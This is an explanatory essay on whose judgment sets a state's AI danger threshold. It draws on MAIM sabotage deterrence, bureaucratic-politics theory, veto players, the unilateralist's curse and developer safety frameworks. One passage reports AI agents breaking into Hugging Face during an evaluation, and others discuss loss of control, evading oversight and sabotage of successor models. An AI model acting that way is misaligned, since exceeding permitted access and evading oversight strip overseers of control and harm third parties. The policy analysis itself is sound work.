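# Whose judgment sets a state's AI danger threshold

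## What a state's AI danger threshold is and why rivals need to know it

An AI danger threshold is the level of AI capability at which an actor would stop, restrict or attack an AI project for fear of losing control of it. The actor can be a person, an agency, a company or a government. A state's rivals care about its effective threshold, which is the level at which the state as a whole would act, whatever its ministers, generals and engineers separately believe.

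The states in question are mostly the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable AI models. Some of those companies openly aim to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly every intellectual task. Governments fear that a rival might build it first and dominate everyone else, or that it might escape its builder's control. The danger threshold concerns the fear of losing control. Strategists have proposed several ways for the two powers to restrain each other, and the best known work only if each side can roughly predict when the other would act.

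### Three acts, and a threshold for each

A government that has reached its threshold can respond in three ways. It can order a domestic developer to stop training or running a model. It can let the project continue but limit who may use the model and for what. Or it can sabotage a rival's project through covert tampering, cyberattacks or, at the extreme, bombing data centres.

A state need not do all three at the same level of capability, because the consequences differ so much. A halt gives a rival an advantage, a limit on release loses a company some customers, and sabotage risks war. A government that trusts its own engineers and distrusts foreign ones might attack a project abroad at a level it would allow at home, while one that fears escalation might shut down its own laboratories long before it acted against anyone else's. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence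 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either power going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think this could change if a rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves rapidly, and they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962.

In that scenario, though, the attacker mainly fears a rival's victory. Barnett and Scher (2025) note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that either fear could motivate sabotage, and the two attacks would look the same from outside. So a state's threats against its rivals are poor evidence of its danger threshold. A halt to its own project is better evidence, because fear of a rival's victory wouldn't lead a state to stop its own work, though fear of misuse could.

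Restrictions on public release don't prevent a model from causing harm during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) lists the episode among recent cases of loss of control. An official who worries about such tests will want a halt at a level where a colleague who worries only about what customers do with the model would accept a limit on release.

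### What counts as losing control

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Specialists agree on little beyond that. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions and found that they differ on how capable the system must be and on whether people could ever regain control. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment by a large international panel, reserves the term for cases with no clear way to regain control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models does not require the loss to be irreversible. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader still and includes a system that departs from rules its operators set. One policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026)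 called the concept "poorly defined to date"; taken literally, it already covers a chatbot that gets round a guardrail.

Stix and colleagues sort cases of loss of control by how much harm they do and how hard that harm is to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm but stays below the level that US agencies treat as a national event. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can contain, perhaps with great effort and expense. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction.

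Officials who define loss of control differently can make the same promise but have different thresholds. Suppose two officials in one government both promise to act before their country loses control of an AI system. If one uses the senators' wording, the Hugging Face break-in suggests that the moment to act has passed. If the other uses the International AI Safety Report's wording, that moment may be years away.

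### Deterrence by sabotage and deterrence by shared fate

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. MAIM is a deterrence regime in which states hold back from a bid for AI dominance because they expect rivals to sabotage it. They argue that a state with sole possession of superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone could answer them, and might even neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces. Because no promise of good behaviour would reassure those rivals, they would disrupt the project before it was complete, starting with covert sabotage and escalating to open cyberattacks and physical strikes if that failed.

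Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, liken MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Unlike Cold War deterrence, which threatened retaliation after an attack, MAIM threatens a preemptive strike. They most want to deter recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. They regard it as the most likely route to dominance and also a likely route to losing control, because people would supervise very little of the work.

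Under shared-fate deterrence, states hold back without any threat of sabotage because each fears that an uncontrolled AI would harm it, whoever built it. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make the core of the case in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They argue that the pace a state would need to win a decisive military advantage also raises the risk of losing control, so states should prefer to go slowly and cooperate.

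Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put this logic into a formal model. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that its system escapes control and ruins both. Let $C$ be the cost of that catastrophe, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. If the rival is pausing, a state does better to pause as well when

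$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\,(1-e^{-B})\,P_{lose}-1, \qquad B=\frac{1-s}{\sigma}$$

and if the rival is racing, it does better to pause only when

$$C \ge \frac{sW}{1-s}\,(e^{B}-1)\,P_{lose}-1.$$

Here $W$ is the size of the winner's advantage (1 means winner takes all), $s$ is the chance that a winner that raced stays in control (0.85), $P_{lose}$ is the state's chance of losing when both sides make the same choice, and $\sigma$ is the uncertainty about whether anyone can build the technology.

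For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with low uncertainty ($\sigma = 0.1$), the first formula gives about 1.6 and the second about 8.9. A state that puts the cost of catastrophe below 1.6 races whatever its rival does, and one that puts it above 8.9 pauses whatever its rival does. Between those values, a state pauses if it expects its rival to pause and races otherwise. The clearest reason why rivals need to know each other's thresholds is that two governments could each be willing to pause if the other did, yet both race because neither knew this about the other.

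The model's threshold is a cost, whereas a danger threshold is a level of capability. The two are linked because officials' estimates of the danger tend to rise as systems grow more capable, and at some level of capability the estimate crosses the model's threshold. The 15 per cent figure is a judgement that Roussel and colleagues drew from surveys of AI researchers. Someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent, and changes nothing else, gets about 2.9 and 5.2 from the same formulas. Any real government will include people who put the risk at 5 per cent, people who put it at 15, and some whose estimates are well outside that range.

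### What has to be true for deterrence to work

Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt, list what a regime of mutual sabotage would need. Each side must communicate clear red lines, meaning limits whose crossing brings a response. The other side must be able to monitor these limits, and they must correspond to the activity that states want to prevent. The state making the threat needs the ability and the will to carry it out. It also has to detect a violation and respond within the "breakout time", which is how long a rival would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level.

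David Abecassis turned similar requirements into a seven-point checklist in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) and judged that MAIM's biggest failing was its red lines. AI systems improve in small steps and across many skills at once, so a developer can approach full automation of AI research without ever taking a step that would justify an attack. Red lines are easier to set in nuclear deterrence. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is a clear red line.

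Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that MAIM can restrain anyone only if the people in charge of a project believe that pressing on would probably bring sabotage or military escalation. They will mostly believe this if they think their adversaries see further progress as extremely dangerous or as a path to domination, so the key people on each side must already believe in MAIM. The paper adds, in a phrase borrowed from the history of nuclear crises, that there is always someone who "doesn't get the word". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), also expects the lack of a shared understanding of the stakes to undermine deterrence.

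Official statements may not give rivals that understanding. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States write a detailed, largely classified framework for deterring attacks on its own AI industry, and a deliberately less specific public posture. That is sensible for deterring thieves and saboteurs. But if a government treated its danger threshold the same way, a rival who read only the public version would not learn where the threshold was.

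Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. The less harm sabotage can do, the less it matters exactly when a rival would try it. But resilience against a rival does not protect a state from its own AI system, so the thresholds for halting a project and restricting a release would matter as much as before.

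### The observability objection

Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that neither power can see the other's progress well enough for MAIM to be safe. Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest to count, but advances in algorithms can matter as much, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025 when it surprised American officials with a strong, cheaply built model. Progress may also come in many laboratories at once, in bursts too quick for intelligence services to follow. The spying needed to track a rival's progress could itself start a crisis, since a spy who measures that progress can also steal it.

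American analysts could overestimate or underestimate China's progress. They might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence, and set off an attack. Or they might miss a new model design and do nothing while China pulled ahead.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict. They reply that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM at least includes proposed remedies, such as inspections and graduated responses. They expect self-improvement to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to notice it. They also deny that red lines must be precise. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has seemed eager to test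 that threshold.

The first part of the reply is fair. If states would spy, guess and panic anyway, a proposal to make them do it in a more orderly way is not to blame. But the practical difficulty largely remains. Abecassis had already noticed that the remedy is circular, because states are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they cannot tell when the threat should apply. The chosen red line is also getting harder to identify. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish fully autonomous AI research from research that AI merely assists, and by October 2026 Rendall and colleagues thought the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle were arguably under way, because coding agents now do so much of the engineering work in AI. Somebody has to judge when assistance has become autonomy, and two competent people could disagree by a year about when that happened.

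Both sides of this exchange focus mostly on how far a rival's technology has come. They pay much less attention to the level at which the rival would act. That level is also unknown, and satellite images of data centres can't reveal it because it depends on what the rival believes.

### Whose belief

Most of this literature relies on the unitary actor assumption, which simplifies a state to one mind with one set of beliefs and one will. The wording shows this. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the MAIM authors' own summary in TIME, considers how "the U.S." might respond if "Beijing" took the lead. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, starts from the possibility that the United States or China "thinks" the other is on the verge of success. Hendrycks and Khoja write that sabotage of superintelligence projects comes "whenever a rival perceives them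 as imminent threats". That claim depends heavily on the word "perceives", but the sentence doesn't specify who in the rival state does the perceiving.

Hendrycks and Khoja consider the people inside the state at one point, when they answer critics who doubted that governments would have the foresight to act. They reply that intelligence officers need little excuse to spy, that cyber command needs little excuse to prepare attacks, and that many American national security analysts already understand the stakes. They then assume that Chinese analysts are just as alert. This may all be true, but it shows only that officials would prepare options. Hendrycks and Khoja offer no evidence about whether a president or a party leader would use one.

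Roussel and colleagues have the same gap. They say that decisions are driven more by perceptions of the danger than by the danger itself. To show that perceptions are changing, they cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls (61 per cent of Americans in one survey saw AI as a risk to humanity) and government actions such as the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries acknowledged the risks of advanced AI. Of these three groups, only governments can order a project to stop. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge, as a limitation of their model, that policy comes from many agents within each nation, each playing their own game. The theory of bureaucratic politics starts from the same premise.

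The assumption works only when everyone who matters agrees, and they disagree about how likely loss of control is, when it might happen and even what it means. The analyst therefore has to identify whose beliefs "the state believes" refers to. That means finding the people who could halt, restrict or attack a project, gathering each person's estimate of the level at which control would fail, and combining the estimates the way that state turns separate judgements into one action. The analyst has to do this separately for halting, restricting and attacking, check the result against what the state shows outsiders, and repeat the process when the people change.

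## Working out whose judgment decides

When people say that an official's estimate of the danger "counts", they may mean that the official has the legal authority to stop a project, gives a yes or no that changes what happens, or knows more than anyone else about the AI system. A different official may fit each description.

Suppose only a country's technology minister can legally order a developer to stop training a model. The minister has no technical background and signs whatever the president's security adviser recommends. The adviser relies on a two-page summary of a long report by an engineer on the developer's safety team, who tested the model for months. The adviser's judgment therefore decides whether training stops. If the engineer is alarmed but the adviser isn't, training continues.

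To predict what this state will do, an analyst most needs to know the adviser's estimate. The adviser is decisive, meaning that the state would act differently if the adviser changed their mind and everyone else did not. Several people can be decisive at once, for example when two officials must both sign an order and both are ready to. Nobody is decisive when five officials vote unanimously and a majority is enough.

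The minister's and the engineer's estimates are still worth having. The minister could one day refuse to sign, and the law is the easiest place to start because it is usually public. The engineer's estimate helps predict how the adviser's estimate will change, provided the summary conveys the engineer's alarm.

### Officials who bargain, and presidents who overrule them

Political scientists have argued since the late 1960s about who decides foreign policy, and much of the argument concerns the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, explained the American blockade in three ways. The first treats the government as a single rational chooser, and the second treats its actions as the output of large organisations following their routines. The third, known as bureaucratic politics, treats policy as the outcome of bargaining among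 officials who share power and see different sides of a problem. The outcome may be something that none of them intended.

The air strike that never happened is one of Allison's best examples. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first preferred a "surgical" strike on the missile sites alone. The Air Force had classed the missiles as mobile, so it planned a much larger bombardment, and its commander would promise no more than 90 per cent effectiveness for a small one. On Allison's account, that estimate ruled out the surgical strike. The following week, civilian experts looked again and found that moving the missiles would take six days. The Air Force estimate may therefore have decided the matter, even though Kennedy had the authority and the civilian experts had better information.

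Allison and Halperin (1972), in *Bureaucratic Politics*, developed the bargaining explanation further, though they did not think it excluded the traditional one. They expected an official's position to reflect mainly the interests of the official's organisation, and to a lesser extent personal interests and the official's idea of the job.

If they are right, a state's AI danger threshold may match nobody's estimate. A safety team that wants a halt and a chief executive who wants none could settle on a delayed release, which neither proposed. Disputes can also delay action. In 1962 ten days passed between the decision to fly a spy plane over western Cuba and the flight that photographed the missiles, partly because the CIA and the Air Force were arguing about whose pilots should go. If AI capability is rising quickly, a similar dispute over who may inspect a model would raise the level of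 capability at which the state actually acts.

Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, argued that this view excuses presidents too easily. A president picks the officials, decides who gets a hearing and can dismiss anyone who disagrees too much, so their preferences are not independent of the president's. Officials' views also often differ from what their department's interests would suggest. During the missile crisis, the Secretary of Defense was less inclined to use force than the military, and two of the most important advisers, Robert Kennedy and Theodore Sorensen, were loyal to the president rather than to any department. When a missile battery in Cuba shot down an American spy plane, President Kennedy overruled his advisers' decision to bomb a battery in return.

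Krasner also re-examined Allison's evidence. The quarrel between the CIA and the Air Force accounts for only five of the ten days, and engine failure and bad weather account for the rest. Kennedy had other reasons to prefer a blockade to an air strike, including the comparison with Pearl Harbor, and he had learned from the Bay of Pigs to distrust military estimates. Kennedy had also ruled out both diplomacy and doing nothing, which Krasner considers the most important decision of the crisis. Agencies make policy on their own only when the president isn't paying attention, and what presidents pay attention to depends on what they value.

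Presidents can also change whose judgment decides. Ahne and McBrien (2012) describe how Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger restructured the American intelligence apparatus before the Arab–Israeli war of 1973 to concentrate foreign policy decisions in the White House. An analyst who relied on the formal division of responsibilities would have overestimated the departments' influence.

For AI, Krasner's view implies that the leader's own estimate sets the threshold whenever the leader is engaged. An analyst would then mainly need to find out whether the leader is engaged, and who acts by default if not. But Krasner concedes that presidents have less control over how others carry out an order. Kennedy told the Navy to move the blockade closer to Cuba to give the Soviet leader more time, but the ships apparently did not move promptly. An order to halt an AI project would likewise depend on the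 company's own engineers, who would have to find and shut down every running copy of the model.

### Why a leader would bargain at all

Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, found the logic of Allison's models loose. They ask why presidents would bargain with people whom they appointed and can dismiss. One possible reason is that subordinates have supporters elsewhere, especially in Congress, who can make trouble for the president. Another is that subordinates know things the president doesn't. They can influence which problems reach the president, what advice comes with them and how the president's orders are carried out. This advantage is greatest when presidents don't realise how little they know, because those who do can consult someone else.

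The political scientist Elizabeth Saunders developed the idea of outside support in her work on how democracies go to war. Leaders bargain with elites such as legislators, generals and senior officials, whose open opposition would seriously harm them, and make concessions to keep their support. A leader who privately wanted to halt an AI project might therefore wait until the generals would back it, while one who saw no need for a halt might order one to keep the support of an important group of legislators. In both cases the leader makes the decision, but the leader's private estimate of the danger is a poor guide to the state's threshold.

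Bendor and Hammond criticize Allison for not properly separating differences in belief from differences in goals. Two officials may agree that a model has a one in ten chance of escaping control and still set different thresholds, because one of them would accept that risk to stay ahead of a rival. Two others may have the same goals but disagree about the chance of escape. New test results could settle the disagreement about the chance, but they would do little to settle the one about whether the risk is worth taking, so those officials would have to bargain or let someone else decide.

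Allison's model also has little about hierarchy, even though it describes politics inside one. Bendor and Hammond point out that an organisation's structure determines who compares which options, which can change the choice. A trade ministry might weigh a government tester's warning against lost exports, while a defence ministry would weigh it against a rival's progress. Bendor and Hammond conclude that the bargaining model has so many variables that it is hard to use even for the missile crisis. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, found that some of the conceptual problems remained in the 1999 revised edition of Allison's book.

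The evidence for bargaining is better for some decisions than for others. Bendor and Hammond cite a 1975 study in which Kohl tested several models and found that bureaucratic politics flourished mainly when the president and close aides paid little attention or had no clear preference. An attack on a rival's data centre would surely get a leader's attention, and halting the country's leading AI project would too in most circumstances, so Krasner is probably the better guide to both. A limit on who may use a new model is closer to routine regulation, and the outcome could easily depend on which agency handles it.

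### Veto players, and what happens if nobody agrees

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, offers a simpler way to compare governments, based on their veto players, the people or bodies that have to agree before the status quo can change. A constitution creates some veto players, such as a president or a chamber of parliament. Others are political parties, such as the members of a governing coalition. Legislation in the United States needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, unless two-thirds majorities in both chambers override the president, while in Greece it needs only the parliament's. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis argues that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows or as their views move further apart.

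Applying this to an AI threshold requires knowing the status quo. In a country where a developer needs no permission to train a model, the status quo is that training continues. Everyone who must agree to a halt is then a veto player, so training stops only when the least worried of them agrees. Suppose the country then passes a law that allows training to continue only while all of those people renew a licence. The status quo is now a halt, and the most worried of them can cause one by refusing to sign. The state therefore acts at a much lower level of AI capability, even though the people and their beliefs have not changed.

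The status quo can also differ between acts. A leader may need parliament's vote to shut down a domestic company but be able to order a covert cyberattack abroad without any vote. The state could then reach its threshold for sabotage before its threshold for a halt, even if all its officials considered sabotage more dangerous.

The threshold of a body with many members depends on its internal decision rule. If a committee of nine decides by majority, it agrees to a halt when its fifth most worried member does. If the committee is closely divided, a single new member can shift its view, even though it looks like a single actor to outsiders.

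### Five beliefs and four rules

A small example shows how much the decision rule can matter. Put AI capability on a scale from 0 to 100, and suppose that five actors would each halt a domestic project at a different level:

- the developer's safety team at 50
- the intelligence agency at 65
- the military planners at 70
- the political leader at 75
- the developer's chief executive at 80

The state's threshold depends on how these separate judgments become one action.

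| Decision rule | State's threshold | Whose estimate sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Any one actor can halt | 50 | Safety team |
| A majority decides | 70 | Military planners |
| The political leader decides | 75 | Political leader |
| All must agree to halt | 80 | Chief executive |

Under majority rule, the project halts at 70, when a third vote joins those of the safety team (at 50) and the intelligence agency (at 65). If all must agree, the project continues until the chief executive also wants a halt. The threshold moves by 30 points from the top of the table to the bottom, even though no one's beliefs have changed. A rival that knew all five numbers but not the rule could only place the threshold within that 30-point range.

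The average of the five estimates is 68, which is a poor summary because no rule in the table produces it and none of the five actors would halt there.

The table also shows whose judgment is worth studying. Under majority rule, the safety team could become far more frightened and drop from 50 to 20 without changing the state's threshold, but if the military planners moved from 70 to 66, the threshold would move with them. An analyst with limited time should therefore work out early, even roughly, which rule the state uses, because the rule determines which estimates need to be accurate.

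Few governments follow any of these rules exactly. A more general method is to list every group of actors that could bring about a halt if its members agreed. A group acts once its least worried member is ready, and the state acts as soon as the first group does. If $t_i$ is the threshold of actor $i$ and $W$ is the list of groups, the state's threshold is

$$T=\min_{G\in W}\ \max_{i\in G}\ t_i .$$

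Suppose the safety team can stop a training run only with the chief executive's consent, and the political leader can order a halt only if the intelligence agency certifies the danger. The first pair is ready to act at 80 and the second at 75, so the state's threshold is 75. Now suppose a new law lets the intelligence agency and the military planners suspend a project together. They are ready to act at 70, so the state's threshold falls to 70, although the leader has lost no powers.

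The list should contain the groups that could act in practice. If the leader always follows the security adviser, as the minister did in the imagined country above, the calculation should use the adviser's number instead of the leader's. The analyst also needs a separate list for each act, because a chief executive can help halt or restrict the company's own model but doesn't belong in a group that orders an attack.

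This method uses only the order of the estimates. It doesn't assume that the step from 50 to 60 is as large as the step from 70 to 80, which no existing measure of AI capability would justify.

### How far apart the rules are likely to be

The 30-point range came from numbers chosen for the example. With a few assumptions it is possible to work out how large the range should usually be. Suppose that each of $n$ actors draws a threshold independently from the same normal distribution, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected lowest and highest thresholds are then

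$$\mu - c_n\sigma \quad\text{and}\quad \mu + c_n\sigma, \qquad c_n=n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. For five actors $c_n$ is 1.163. If individual thresholds have a standard deviation of 10 points, a state where any one actor can halt should act about 11.6 points below the mean, and a state where all must agree should act about 11.6 points above it. Majority rule and rule by one person both give the mean on average. A majority is easier to predict, however: the middle one of five independent estimates varies only about half as much as a single person's estimate.

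Adding actors pushes the extremes further out, but by less each time. The value of $c_n$ is 0.564 for two actors and 1.539 for ten, and it rises more from two to five than from five to ten.

In reality officials' estimates are not independent. They read the same test results, attend the same briefings and, if Krasner is right, owe their jobs to a leader who chose people of similar outlook. Suppose that every pair of estimates has the same correlation $r$. Each threshold can then be split into a part that all the actors share and a part of its own:

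$$t_i=\mu+\sigma\left(\sqrt{r}\,Z+\sqrt{1-r}\;e_i\right).$$

$Z$ is the shared part and $e_i$ is the part peculiar to actor $i$. A change in $Z$ moves all five thresholds up or down together, so it does nothing to separate the lowest from the highest. Only the individual parts do that, and their standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{1-r}$. The expected lowest and highest thresholds are therefore

$$\mu \pm 1.163\,\sigma\sqrt{1-r}.$$

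When $\sigma$ is 10 points, the distance from the mean falls from 11.6 points to 8.2 with a correlation of 0.5, and to 3.7 with a correlation of 0.9.

A high correlation makes the decision rule less important, but it doesn't make the state easier to predict. At a correlation of 0.9, the shared part has a standard deviation of about 9.5 points. One persuasive briefing could move everybody by that much, which is more than the expected gap between the most and least cautious rules. An analyst studying such a government would do better to find out what is in the briefings than to study the constitution.

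The five estimates in the example have a standard deviation of about 11.5 around their own mean. Because they come from people in one government, this figure already leaves out whatever those people share, and multiplying it by the correlation formula's $\sqrt{1-r}$ would count the correlation twice. Using 11.5 directly gives expected extremes of about 55 and 81, close to the actual 50 and 80. The correction is needed only when $\sigma$ comes from elsewhere, such as a survey of unconnected experts.

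The assumption that everyone draws from the same distribution is also optimistic. Unlike a safety team, a chief executive loses money in a halt, so their thresholds probably differ for reasons other than chance. Such differences widen the range of thresholds, and more shared briefings won't remove them.

### Developers who cannot stop one another

So far the actors have shared one project, but several companies in the same country may be building similar models, and none of them can stop the others on its own. If four developers halt and one continues, the country still gets the dangerous model. Unless the government steps in, development stops only at the threshold of the least worried developer.

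Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Any one of many people can take a step that affects everyone. They all want what is best for everyone, but they misjudge the step's value by different amounts. The person who overestimates it most will be the one who acts, so harmful steps happen too often. In 1859, for instance, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought a few could do little harm, did so, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

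In their model, each of $N$ agents estimates the true value $V$ of the step with an independent error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the probability that at least one agent acts is

$$P = 1 - F(-V)^N .$$

Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the step is harmful, with a true value of −1. A single agent would take it with a probability of about 16 per cent. The probability that at least one agent takes it is about 50 per cent with four agents, 58 per cent with five and 82 per cent with ten. If five agents took a majority vote and kept to the result, the probability of taking the step would be about 3 per cent.

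For AI developers, the step is to keep training beyond some level of capability. Five careful companies, each of which would probably stop in time on its own, are more likely than not to include one that carries on, even if none of them is greedy or reckless. Commercial pressure makes this more likely. But the companies also see many of the same public test results, so their errors are correlated and the true probability is lower than the model gives.

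Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The agents can pool their information or agree to be bound by a vote. They can also correct for the curse on their own. An agent about to act should consider that everybody else may have looked at the same step and declined. In a version of the model where the true values also vary, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, two agents do best if each acts only on an estimate above 0.54. For four agents, the threshold rises to 1. A developer that followed this advice would stop earlier if it had more competitors.

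Competition gives developers a reason to continue past the level they consider dangerous. A company that stops alone loses its customers and prevents nothing if a competitor trains the same model a few months later. Its managers may believe that the danger begins at level 60 and still carry on to 80 because they think stopping alone is pointless. An analyst should therefore ask a developer at what level it would stop if everyone else did, and at what level it would stop alone.

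Critics of the unilateralist's curse doubt that lone actors do more harm than good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points to an admission by Bostrom and colleagues that the historical record does not clearly favour conformity. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. They reply that successful mavericks may be more memorable than unsuccessful ones, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons. This dispute does not affect the prediction that development will stop later when there are more developers and no authority over them.

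The bias reverses when any one of many actors can block a step. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. If a project is worth pursuing, with a true value of +1, and any of five regulators can forbid it, the same calculation again gives a 58 per cent probability that at least one will forbid it by mistake. A country with many licensing bodies will therefore tend to stop safe projects, just as one with many independent developers will tend to continue dangerous ones.

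Vetoes that can block a halt have the opposite effect to vetoes that can block a project. If five ministries must all approve an order to stop, the most optimistic of them can keep a dangerous project running. An analyst has to check what the vetoes block before concluding that a state with many of them is cautious.

### What the calculation leaves out

These models assume that each actor has a fixed threshold and acts on it openly, but officials bargain. The military planners might accept a halt at 65, below their own threshold, in return for control of the project when it resumes. They might also agree to a lesser measure, such as confining the model to one secure site. The calculated threshold for a halt could then be correct but never be used, because officials had already compromised.

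The decision rule can also give officials a reason to misstate their estimates. If the political leader averages the advisers' estimates, each adviser gains by exaggerating. A safety team whose true estimate is 50 could report 30 and pull the average down from 68 to 64. Under a majority vote on the five thresholds, the same exaggeration changes nothing, because the middle estimate is still 70. When advisers in a government report extreme numbers, it may be because they expect the leader to average them.

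Actors also revise their estimates in response to one another. If the safety team resigned in protest when a model reached 50, the intelligence agency might decide that its own threshold of 65 was too high. Experts often still disagree after full briefings and long discussion, although Bostrom and colleagues note that, in theory, rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions cannot keep disagreeing. But one actor's alarm can lead several others to lower their thresholds within days, so five estimates gathered separately over a year may not match what the same people would do together in a crisis.

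Officials define loss of control differently, so their numbers may not refer to the same danger. Ranking their estimates on one scale makes sense only after the analyst has asked each official what they think would happen at the number they gave.

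## Gathering the estimates of developers and their safety teams

An analyst should begin with developers, because they see a new model before anyone else does and many of them publish the capability levels that worry them. But the published level is usually the one at which the company promises extra precautions. The level at which it would stop work is different, and its executives may never have written it down. Its safety team may have a third level in mind.

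### Where developers publish their levels

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. Eleven other companies have since adopted something similar, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The table uses Anthropic's policy as of July 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as of September 2025.

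| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level for AI-accelerated research | AI doubles the pace of progress, or a model could replace all the company's researchers and engineers | "High": AI helps each researcher as much as a mid-career engineer would. "Critical": a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or a research agent outperforms human scientists | AI makes progress substantially faster (about twice the 2020–2024 rate), or a model could replace any team of AI researchers |
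| Level for loss of control | A model with wide access could sabotage the training or use of its successors | No formal level; a list of research topics includes evading safeguards and self-replication | Exploratory levels for models that could get round basic oversight |
| Who judges | The company, with a Responsible Scaling Officer overseeing compliance | A Safety Advisory Group recommends; the chief executive or a delegate decides | Internal governance councils |
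| Who can overrule | The board and, ultimately, the founders | The board | No named person |
| What follows at the research level | Goals for security, monitoring and alignment research, and further reports | High: stronger security. Critical: a halt until adequate safeguards exist | Stronger security, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |

A company could pass one of the research levels and still be far from another, even though the levels look alike. If AI has doubled a developer's rate of progress, the developer is at Anthropic's level and probably near Google DeepMind's. To reach OpenAI's Critical level by speed alone, it would have to speed up by another factor of two and a half and keep that pace for several months. Critical is also the only research level in the table that requires a halt.

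These documents change quickly. Anthropic lists 8 July 2026 as the effective date of version 3.4 of its policy, the fifth version since February. Before February, Anthropic's next research threshold was a model's ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one, the ability to compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company had changed the threshold again by August. An analyst who quotes a threshold without its version number may be quoting one that no longer applies.

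### Who applies them

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is Sam McCandlish, one of its founders. Staff can report violations anonymously, and those with ordinary clearance can read the company's unredacted risk reports. A safety researcher can therefore know about a danger and object to it, but has no power to stop anything. When Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that competitors' models already pose the same risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, must both approve the report.

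The founders can probably overrule that trust. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the prospectus for the company's public share sale that the founders will largely run Anthropic through a special class of share and that, together with the employees, they can overrule the trust. Ordinary shareholders have less influence. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* notes that Anthropic warns them they may find it hard to replace directors and managers. An analyst studying Anthropic therefore needs the founders' estimates most. At OpenAI, the chief executive's estimate matters most, followed by those of the directors who could reverse a decision.

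None of these frameworks lets the safety team halt a project on its own. Its members are mostly in the position of the engineer in the earlier example, whose long report reached the decision-maker as a two-page summary. They could still refuse to work or resign together, and a company that depends on scarce specialists would have to take that seriously.

### What a declaration commits a company to

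Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that the company would pause if it could not keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that language. The company argued that stopping alone would let less careful developers take the lead. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, including its key commitments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reserved the option to relax their precautions if competitors did not match them.

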